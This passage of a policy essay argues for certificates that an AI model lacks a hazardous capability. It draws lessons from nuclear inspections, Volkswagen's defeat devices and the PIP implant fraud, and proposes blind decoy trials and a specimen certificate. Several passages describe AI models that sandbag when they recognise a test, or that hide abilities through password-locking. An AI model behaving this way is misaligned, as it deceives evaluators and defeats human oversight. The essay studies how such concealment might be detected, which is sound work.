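- undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state

The agency therefore bases a positive conclusion on three findings of no evidence. This is reasonable only if its inspectors would probably have found a secret programme, and the agency gives no probability for that. No state seems to have been caught hiding a weapons programme while it held the broader conclusion. But most of these states probably had nothing to hide, so the record is weak evidence that inspectors would detect a secret programme. The older system failed its best-known test, in Iraq.

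The IAEA adjusts its conclusions to the access it has. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that it drew the broader conclusion for 75 of the 137 states with both agreements. For another 61, it could conclude only that *declared* material remained in peaceful use. In the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, its conclusion covers material in selected facilities. It draws no conclusion about North Korea, where it cannot carry out inspections. A state can also lose the broader conclusion, and the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) reports that one did. AI laboratories could grade their statements in a similar way, making a weaker one about a model they could only query and none if the seller refused elicitation.

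Enriching uranium for a bomb takes specialised equipment and usually leaves physical traces that nuclear inspectors can look for. Inspectors could similarly look for the thousands of chips needed to train a frontier model. But restoring a removed capability may take one chip for less than a day, as it did with the protein models, and an inspector is unlikely to notice that.

### Iraq in 2003

In December 2002, Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages claiming that it had no weapons of mass destruction. UN inspectors had returned in November, and by March 2003 they had carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites, in addition to the IAEA's nuclear inspections. The IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded later that month.

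The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than 1,000 people, then searched the country with more access than any previous inspectors had been given. Its 2004 report concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. Iraq's central claim had been true, but Iraq could not convince the governments that doubted it.

One reason was that Iraq had secretly destroyed many of the weapons without inspectors present and kept few reliable records. In January 2003 the chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, described an Iraqi air force document that left 6,500 chemical bombs unaccounted for. Neither Blix nor Iraq could show whether the bombs existed. The Survey Group also found that Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to think Iraq might still have such weapons.

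The doubters also remembered 1991, which gave them reason to expect concealment and distrust inspections. Suppose someone thought it 90% likely that Iraq had a hidden stockpile and gave inspectors a 50% chance of finding it if it existed. By Bayes' rule, a clean search would have lowered the probability only to 82%. Someone who began at 50% and gave inspectors an 80% chance would have ended at 17%. These numbers are illustrative. Some governments may also have had reasons for war that no inspection could have changed.

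South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the non-proliferation treaty in 1991. It disclosed this in 1993 and gave the IAEA wide access to its sites and its enrichment plant's records. These records let inspectors compare the uranium the plant had produced with what remained, and they found no sign that South Africa had kept a weapon.

If the seller of the grid model deletes attack code from the training data and keeps no record, it may be telling the truth and still be unable to prove it. It would do better to let the laboratory observe the removal, and to keep the logs and an unfiltered version for comparison.

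The threshold mattered in Iraq too. The *New York Times* reported in 2014 that American troops had found roughly 5,000 chemical shells, warheads and bombs since the invasion, all made before 1991. A literal claim that Iraq contained no chemical weapons would therefore have been wrong, even though it had no active weapons programme.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Every car sold in the United States needs a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains that manufacturers must certify to the EPA that their cars will meet emission limits. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars that met the limits in the laboratory but produced up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides in normal driving.

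The software in the Volkswagen cars turned the emission controls fully on only when it detected an official test. According to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software recognised a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. A car on laboratory rollers follows a fixed pattern of speeds while nobody turns the steering wheel, so the test is easy to recognise. Repeating the official test would have produced the same clean result each time.

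Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, exposed the gap between laboratory and road emissions. They put portable equipment in two Volkswagens and a BMW and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the nitrogen oxide limit and the other 5 to 20 times, though both had passed the laboratory test. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit.

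The researchers published these results in 2014. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* confirms that regulators uncovered the software after independent analysis. This took more than another year because Volkswagen blamed technical faults and admitted the deception only when regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 diesel models.

The researchers didn't need Volkswagen's permission, since anyone can buy or rent a car. They also didn't need to know how the software worked, because the car's emissions were normally high and an ordinary drive revealed them. The owners had little reason to complain, because the pollution mostly harmed other people. The electricity company would likewise have little reason to report that its coding model was better at hacking than the certificate suggested.

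Some AI models underperform only when they recognise a test. This method should work on them if the laboratory can disguise its tasks as real work or observe the model in use. It would fail on a password-locked model, which hides its ability in ordinary use too. A laboratory also can't wait for customers to use a model for hacking, because hacking is much rarer than driving and people try to hide it.

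A week after announcing the violations, the EPA told manufacturers that it was adding tests to look for defeat devices, the legal term for such software. An official said the agency would not tell them what the tests involved. AI laboratories should likewise keep some of their tests secret. They could still publish their methods and thresholds, so that readers of a certificate know roughly what the laboratory did.

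### PIP's breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. EU law required a "notified body", an approved private certifier, to check PIP's quality system, and PIP appointed the German company TÜV Rheinland. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone beforehand. TÜV never tested an implant or examined the company's business records.

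After doctors reported an unusual number of ruptured implants, the French medical-products regulator inspected PIP's factory in March 2010 and found unapproved silicone. By then, several hundred thousand women worldwide had received PIP implants.

One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV in Germany for €40,000. According to Brick Court Chambers, a group of London barristers, she argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that it wasn't using an approved silicone. In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine implants or read business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations.

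The court also confirmed that the certifier's role is to protect patients. But it left national courts to decide whether patients could claim compensation from the certifier, as Palmer and Campbell (2017) point out in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*. Those courts had already disagreed. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* describes a 2013 judgment in Toulon that held TÜV liable whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it, while German courts had rejected such claims. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's case in June 2017. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found that TÜV had been negligent.

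The EU ruling gave certifiers a poor incentive, because a certifier that inspects very little is unlikely to find the evidence that would oblige it to inspect further. In TÜV's defence, treating every manufacturer as a possible fraud would make certification much more expensive. The EU has since changed its rules, and notified bodies must now make unannounced visits at least once every five years and test samples of higher-risk devices. The European Commission used the PIP case as a "stress test" while planning the reform. Before adopting a rule for AI certificates, a government could likewise ask whether it would have caught Cedar and Oak, the concealing models from the auditing game.

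AI certifiers have one advantage over TÜV, because a hash exposes any change to a model file, whereas PIP could change its silicone between visits without leaving any obvious trace on the product. To check how the seller trained the model, certifiers would find the equivalent of PIP's invoices useful. Bills for computing, electricity and data might reveal a training run the seller had left out of its records.

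### Comparing the cases

The table compares these certificates with those for AI models on three questions.

| Case | Can the item change after the check? | Can the seller adapt to the test? | Can checkers look beyond what the seller declared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified plants | Yes, if pests reach them in storage or transit | Slightly, by choosing which goods to present | Yes, border officials can open the consignment |
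| Iraq before 1991 | Yes, a state can start new work at any time | Yes, by keeping secret work out of declared buildings | Hardly at all |
| Iraq in 2002 and 2003 | Yes | Yes, by moving or hiding equipment | Yes, almost anywhere |
| Volkswagen | Yes, the software changed the car's behaviour outside the test | Yes, the official procedure was public | Yes, by driving the car on a road |
| PIP | Yes, each batch could contain different silicone | Yes, the certifier announced its visits | Yes, but the certifier did not |
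| Downloadable AI model | The certified file can't, but anyone can retrain a copy | Yes, by training against known tests | Yes for the weights; only with the seller's records for the training |
| Online AI model | Yes, the seller can replace it or change its filters | Yes | Only as far as the seller allows |

The ability to look beyond what a company or government chooses to show seems to matter most. Volkswagen and PIP both adapted to the official check, and in each case an examination that the company hadn't arranged exposed the fraud. Iraq's secret programme came to light only when inspectors could go beyond the declared sites. In 2003, wide access brought inspectors much closer to the truth than the governments that dismissed their findings, but it did not settle the argument.

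Outsiders can examine a downloadable model this way without anyone's consent, as Irregular did with Kimi K3, but they usually start after release, when it is too late to withdraw the model. An online model is harder to examine, so its certificate should give the laboratory a continuing right to test the live service through ordinary customer accounts, without warning the seller.

These deceptions also took years to expose. Volkswagen's cars were on sale for about six years before the company admitted what it had done, and TÜV's first recorded visit to PIP came more than 11 years before the French inspection. Moonshot, by contrast, replaced Kimi K3 after three months with a model that was much better at hacking. An AI certifier therefore can't rely on accidents, lawsuits or outside researchers to reveal its mistakes in time, and has to schedule its own re-examinations within weeks of release.

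## Who could issue, check and recognise the certificates

Re-examining a model within weeks of its release takes skilled staff, a steady budget and a right of access. Four kinds of organisation could provide these, and they differ most in who pays them and which governments would trust them.

| Issuer | Who would pay | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Taxpayers | It can use secret intelligence about threats | Its own government can put pressure on it |
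| Licensed private auditor | Usually the developer | A regulator can take away its licence | It wants the developer's next contract |
| Laboratory accredited under international standards | Usually the seller | Many countries already accept accredited test reports | No settled method exists for testing hazardous AI capabilities |
| International body | Member states | It could hold every country to the same standard | States may not trust it with their companies' secrets |

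### A government institute

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, argues that the United States should vet the most powerful models before release. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is an obvious candidate for the job because it can consult the intelligence agencies, but its budget is only $15 million. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a moderately thorough audit of a frontier developer costs $1 million or more, so that budget would pay for at most about 15 audits. Sexton wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year.

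More money wouldn't protect the institute from political interference. Sexton points out that the June order against Claude Fable 5 followed a call from another company, not a systematic evaluation, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which has similar abilities, received no such order. The comparison doesn't prove favouritism, because officials had a specific report about Fable 5. But a foreign buyer can't tell a safety decision from a political one if the government doesn't publish its reasons.

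### Licensed auditors

The main American proposal for private auditors is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would create "independent verification organizations", which would need a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

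A developer would have to hire one of these organisations if it had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and, over three years, had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. The auditor would have a legal right to unredacted records, staff and systems. It would report to the government at least every six months, and within seven days of finding that an earlier favourable conclusion no longer held. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. A suspension order would have to describe the risk and the conditions for lifting the order. Nobody has published these details for the order against Fable 5.

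The auditor would use these strong powers to judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks, not to certify that a capability is absent. A very useful model could pass that test even if it could build cyberattacks. The bill also wouldn't cover the grid model, because its training used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Sexton adds that the bill never requires anyone to decide, before release, whether a model should be blocked.

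The FRONTIER Act is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's bill tracker, *FRONTIER Act*. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Illinois already has a law that, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), makes it the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

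### Who chooses and pays

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). State rules required polluting plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. The plants chose and paid the auditors, much as American exporters choose and pay the laboratories that test their chips.

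The researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants under different rules. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate team repeated the measurements at some plants (back-checks). In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the readings they reported were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't. The plants they audited also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

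The researchers changed several rules together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A model is also harder to back-check than a chimney, because a second laboratory could miss the same hidden ability as the first. But the result is a strong argument against letting the seller of the grid model choose its own examiner. The FRONTIER bill forbids developers from tying payment for a yearly compliance audit to its result, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again still has a reason to please the developer.

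A government could instead charge every exporter a fee and pay laboratories from a common fund. Assigning laboratories at random would require several qualified ones, and exporters would object to showing their model weights to a laboratory they hadn't chosen. The government could let an exporter reject one laboratory for a stated conflict of interest, then draw at random from the rest.

### Accreditation and mutual recognition

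A laboratory could also apply for accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. National accreditation bodies inspect one another under recognition arrangements set up by two international associations, IAF and ILAC, so that a test report from one country can be accepted in another. Accreditation bodies in the United States and China belong to these arrangements, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) treats membership as one sign that a country is ready for cross-border cooperation on AI.

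Accreditation is therefore one of the few systems that already connect the two countries, but an accreditor can only check a laboratory against an agreed method. Charnock and colleagues mention an early standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for outside AI evaluations, including sufficient technical access. Brundage and colleagues list an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors among the things that still need to be created.

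The Common Criteria, an international standard for computer security, is a closer precedent. Laboratories test products such as firewalls and smart cards against the standard, and a national authority reviews the results and issues a certificate. About 30 countries recognise one another's certificates under the *Arrangement on the Recognition of Common Criteria Certificates* (2014). Some members accept certificates without issuing any, which suits countries without their own laboratories.

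A Common Criteria certificate shows that a product meets a written list of requirements and that evaluators tested it against attackers of a certain strength. It doesn't show that the product is secure in general. Evaluators rate an attack by the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs. This is very close to measuring the effort needed to recover a removed capability, so AI certifiers could adapt the scale instead of inventing one.

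The arrangement's assurance levels run from 1 to 7, but since 2014 members have had to recognise general certificates only up to level 2, which covers attackers with basic abilities. Recognition goes higher only for products tested against requirements the members wrote together. A member can refuse a certificate for systems that handle classified information. China and Russia aren't members. So even friendly states with decades of practice rely on each other's laboratories mainly for ordinary threats, while an exporting state worried about foreign intelligence services wants assurance against much stronger attackers.

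### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies or models. It would check whether each country applies agreed minimum standards, much as existing organisations do for aviation and shipping. A country could fail because its rules are too lax or because it doesn't enforce them (GovAI, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*).

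Members would penalise uncertified countries by refusing goods whose supply chains use AI from those countries, and could also refuse to sell them AI chips. The organisation might also require each member to write these penalties into its own law. Violators would then be punished unless members acted together to prevent it, so punishment would not require joint action as it usually does.

National regulators would deal with the companies, so a developer wouldn't have to show its secrets to foreign inspectors. A country without expertise could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf. This sensible division of work would help a small importing country decide whose certificates to trust.

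The penalties fit manufactured goods better than downloadable models. Customs officers can stop a shipment but not a download of model weights, so one careless regulator could expose every member. Refusing to trade with countries that have large AI industries would also be expensive, and their models matter most. The proposal leaves out military AI. The proposed organisation does not exist, and its certificate for a country would show only that the country's regulator is competent, so someone would still have to test the grid model.

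### How much access buys how much confidence

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by AI Assurance Level, or AAL. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical access | Estimated cost | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries for a few weeks or months, with filters switched on or off | $300,000 to $600,000 | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
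| AAL-2, moderate | Some internal signals, company records and staff interviews, over months | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Everything inside the models, over several years | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring system or the hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, including unannounced inspections and destructive tests of chips | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

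In January 2026 they considered only the first level achievable. They expected the second by mid-2026 and thought the others might be possible in 2027 with heavy investment.

The paper's example of an AAL-1 conclusion is much like a certificate of absence. In it, the auditor finds no evidence, after three weeks of queries, that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. But an audit at this level accepts most of the company's statements without checking them, so it would be a poor basis for exporting the grid model.

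The scale also grades confidence in a whole company, whereas an exporting state issuing a certificate mainly wants to know about one file of model weights. The scale covers the whole company because a developer may have a more dangerous model that the auditor never saw. A laboratory that holds the weights can retrain them as extensively as it likes without monitoring the company for years, but it still needs the company's records to check for hidden training.

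Charnock and colleagues' scheme fits better, because it separates access to the model, information about it and time to test it. When a decision to deploy depends on the result, they recommend full access to the model's internals and comprehensive information, covering the training data, the safety measures and the developer's own test results. An export licence is that kind of decision. They also want evaluators to keep access to the same version after newer ones replace it, so that others can repeat the work.

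Sellers have reasons besides the risk to their trade secrets to resist such deep access. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who can retrain a model may learn how to bypass its safeguards, and that one who works for several developers might carry one company's ideas to another. They think temporary accounts, separated duties and supervised reading rooms can control most of these risks, as they do in other industries.

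### What METR could not rule out

METR's recent work for Anthropic shows how much even an independent review depends on access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models as of the summer, says they are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". One of its stated limitations is that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the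 company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

METR had far more data for a second review, though Anthropic could redact the review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. A testing laboratory and a seller can therefore disagree about whether a model has passed a limit even when they have much the same evidence, so the exporting state needs to decide in advance whose judgement counts.

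METR has been willing to disagree in public. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Such disagreement is easier because METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its reviews, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But the companies provide the access and computing that its evaluations need, and a company that disliked a review could stop inviting METR. A legal right of access, like the one in the FRONTIER bill, would remove that pressure.

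### Sending the laboratory models with known abilities

A regulator can check how often a licensed or accredited laboratory misses hidden capabilities by sending it test models disguised as ordinary work.

Drug testing shows how unreliable laboratories can be when nobody checks them this way. In *Crisis in Drug Testing* (1985), Hansen, Caudill and Boone had clinics send disguised urine samples to the 13 American laboratories that served them. The laboratories' error rates ranged from 0% to 33% on samples containing methadone and from 0% to 100% on samples containing cocaine, so a clinic that knew only the average would have known very little about its own laboratory.

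AI laboratories would be harder to fool, because few companies make frontier models and a mysterious new one would look suspicious. The regulator could get around this by hiding its test among versions of a real product:

1. The seller gives the regulator the filtered grid model that it wants to export, together with the full version, which can write attacks.
2. The regulator's own team password-locks this ability in the full version and confirms that it is still there.
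3. The regulator sends both to the laboratory under code numbers, along with a harmless version that has some odd habits.
4. The laboratory reports on each one, and the regulator compares the reports with what it knows.

The laboratory would know that some of the models might be decoys. Since it wouldn't know which, it would have to examine all of them properly.

Suppose a laboratory catches 27 of 30 models with hidden abilities. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, and if the 30 are a fair sample, the regulator can be 95% confident that the true figure is at least 76%. If the trial also includes 30 harmless models, it takes 60 examinations. Even at $300,000 each, the lowest price Brundage and colleagues give, the trial would cost $18 million, more than CAISI's entire budget.

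A cheaper programme of five decoys a year would usually expose a bad laboratory, since one that catches only half of all concealing models would catch all five about 3% of the time. It couldn't prove that a laboratory is good, because a perfect score on five decoys supports only the claim that the laboratory catches at least 55% of concealing models. Regulators in several countries could share decoys and combine results from laboratories that use the same methods. Regulators would also have to keep making new decoys, because a dishonest seller may be better at hiding abilities than their own teams are.

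### A specimen certificate

Suppose the seller decides to publish the filtered grid model for anyone to download. A certificate might read as follows (all names and figures are invented).

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | GridRepair version 3, original weights. SHA-256 hash: 64 characters, printed in full. Compressed and retrained copies are not covered. |
| Issuer | Laboratory's name, accreditation number and lead examiner's signature. The regulator assigned the laboratory at random and paid it from a central fund. |
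| Claim | Within the effort stated below, we did not find that this model can write working attacks on the listed grid-control software at or above the threshold. |
| Threshold | Completing 10% of attack tasks without human help |
| Not claimed | That the model cannot find flaws, attack other software, or help a skilled attacker |
| Methods | 300 tasks drawn at random from a sealed pool; documents and a search tool; up to 50 million tokens per task; retraining on expert-written attacks, then the same tasks again |
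| Access | Full access to the weights for 60 working days; training records; the unfiltered version for comparison |
| Result as delivered | 0 of 300 tasks (95% upper limit: 1.0%) |
| Result after retraining | 12 of 300 tasks, using $100,000 of computing and 500 example attacks (95% upper limit: 6.4%) |
| Recovery cost | At most $400,000 of computing, 2,000 example attacks and six weeks' work by three specialists. This retraining reached the threshold. A cheaper method may exist. |
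| Sensitivity | In blind trials over the past year, the laboratory caught 27 of 30 models with hidden hacking ability and wrongly flagged 2 of 30 without it. |
| Other models | At least one downloadable model already passes the threshold without retraining. |
| Earlier examinations | None by other laboratories, according to the seller and the regulator's register |
| Expiry | Six months after issue, with re-examinations after four weeks and three months |
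| Withdrawal | If anyone reaches the threshold for less than half the stated recovery cost; if the seller's records prove false; if the laboratory fails a later blind trial; or if new tools lift the delivered model over the threshold |
| Liability | Laboratory: negligence, up to $50 million, with insurance. Seller: false or missing records, without limit. |

Readers can use the blind-trial figures to update their own estimates. A state that thought it 50% likely that the seller was hiding the ability would now put this at about 10%, or 20% if the laboratory's true sensitivity is only 76%. The recovery cost is a separate measure of how hard it would be for a buyer to restore the ability to an honestly filtered model. A criminal group might not have the $400,000 and three specialists needed, but an intelligence service would.

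The entry on other models may matter most to an export decision, because it gives the state a reason to allow the release. It doesn't strengthen the claim that the capability is absent, so the certificate states that claim separately.

Even for a downloadable model, once a certificate expires or is withdrawn, later buyers know not to rely on it, and the change can affect the seller's next application. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption fails, which is safer than waiting for a laboratory to admit a mistake.

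The liability entry departs from the FRONTIER bill, which would protect licensed auditors from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is justified because no laboratory could pay for a national blackout, and few would accept the work if they were liable for one. The bill relies instead on the threat that an auditor could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the auditor had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. But the PIP case suggests that victims need a clear route to compensation from a careless certifier, and capped, insured liability would give them one without bankrupting the laboratory.

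### Keeping the tests secret

A laboratory can't publish all of this evidence. To measure the recovery cost in the specimen, it needs 2,000 working attacks on grid software, and anyone who stole those wouldn't need the model. The retrained copy is just as dangerous, so the laboratory should destroy it and record that it has done so.

Running the test in an enclave would keep the tasks hidden from the seller. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have tried such a system on Nvidia H100 chips, though only with small models that weren't in commercial use. The public certificate can still list the types of task, the number of tasks and a hash of the sealed test set. Another laboratory with the right clearance could later use the hash to confirm that it had the same tasks, then repeat the test.

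Someone also has to decide what the public may see. Anthropic redacted much of METR's work on how fast the company's AI development is accelerating. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder for others to check. McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That may well be true, but the company had a stake in what it was deciding. METR at least had the right to disclose whether its conclusions depended on redacted material. Under the FRONTIER bill, the Under Secretary could read the full report and rule on whether a redaction went too far.

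### Why rivals would refuse each other's laboratories

Suppose the United States and China each had a laboratory examine one of the other's models. Either laboratory, given full access, could copy the model, or use it to find flaws in the other country's software and keep them secret. Either government could also order its laboratory to issue a false result. The tests would reveal which attacks a state knows about, so each side might hold back its best ones. Trager and colleagues want special precautions against states using a monitoring body to get leading developers' technology.

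*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists three problems for states that test each other's models: making sure the model being tested is the right one, protecting both sides' secrets, and making the test effective. Enclaves could help with the first two, though perhaps not against a well-funded state. The paper suggests that physical access can often make up for weak technology, which is another argument for a neutral data centre that both countries guard.

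In a direct sale, the two states may not need to trust each other's laboratories, because each could rely on its own to check for the risk it cares about. The exporting state's laboratory could look for hazardous capabilities, and the importing state's could look for a backdoor. Both could test the same file in the neutral data centre, and the sale would go ahead only if both signed. However, either state could block a sale for reasons unrelated to safety.

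Third countries without their own laboratories, including many where an electricity company might want the grid model, would have to rely on someone else's judgement. They could reasonably give more weight to a certificate signed by both rivals, since the rivals are unlikely to have conspired, though their laboratories could still miss the same hazard.
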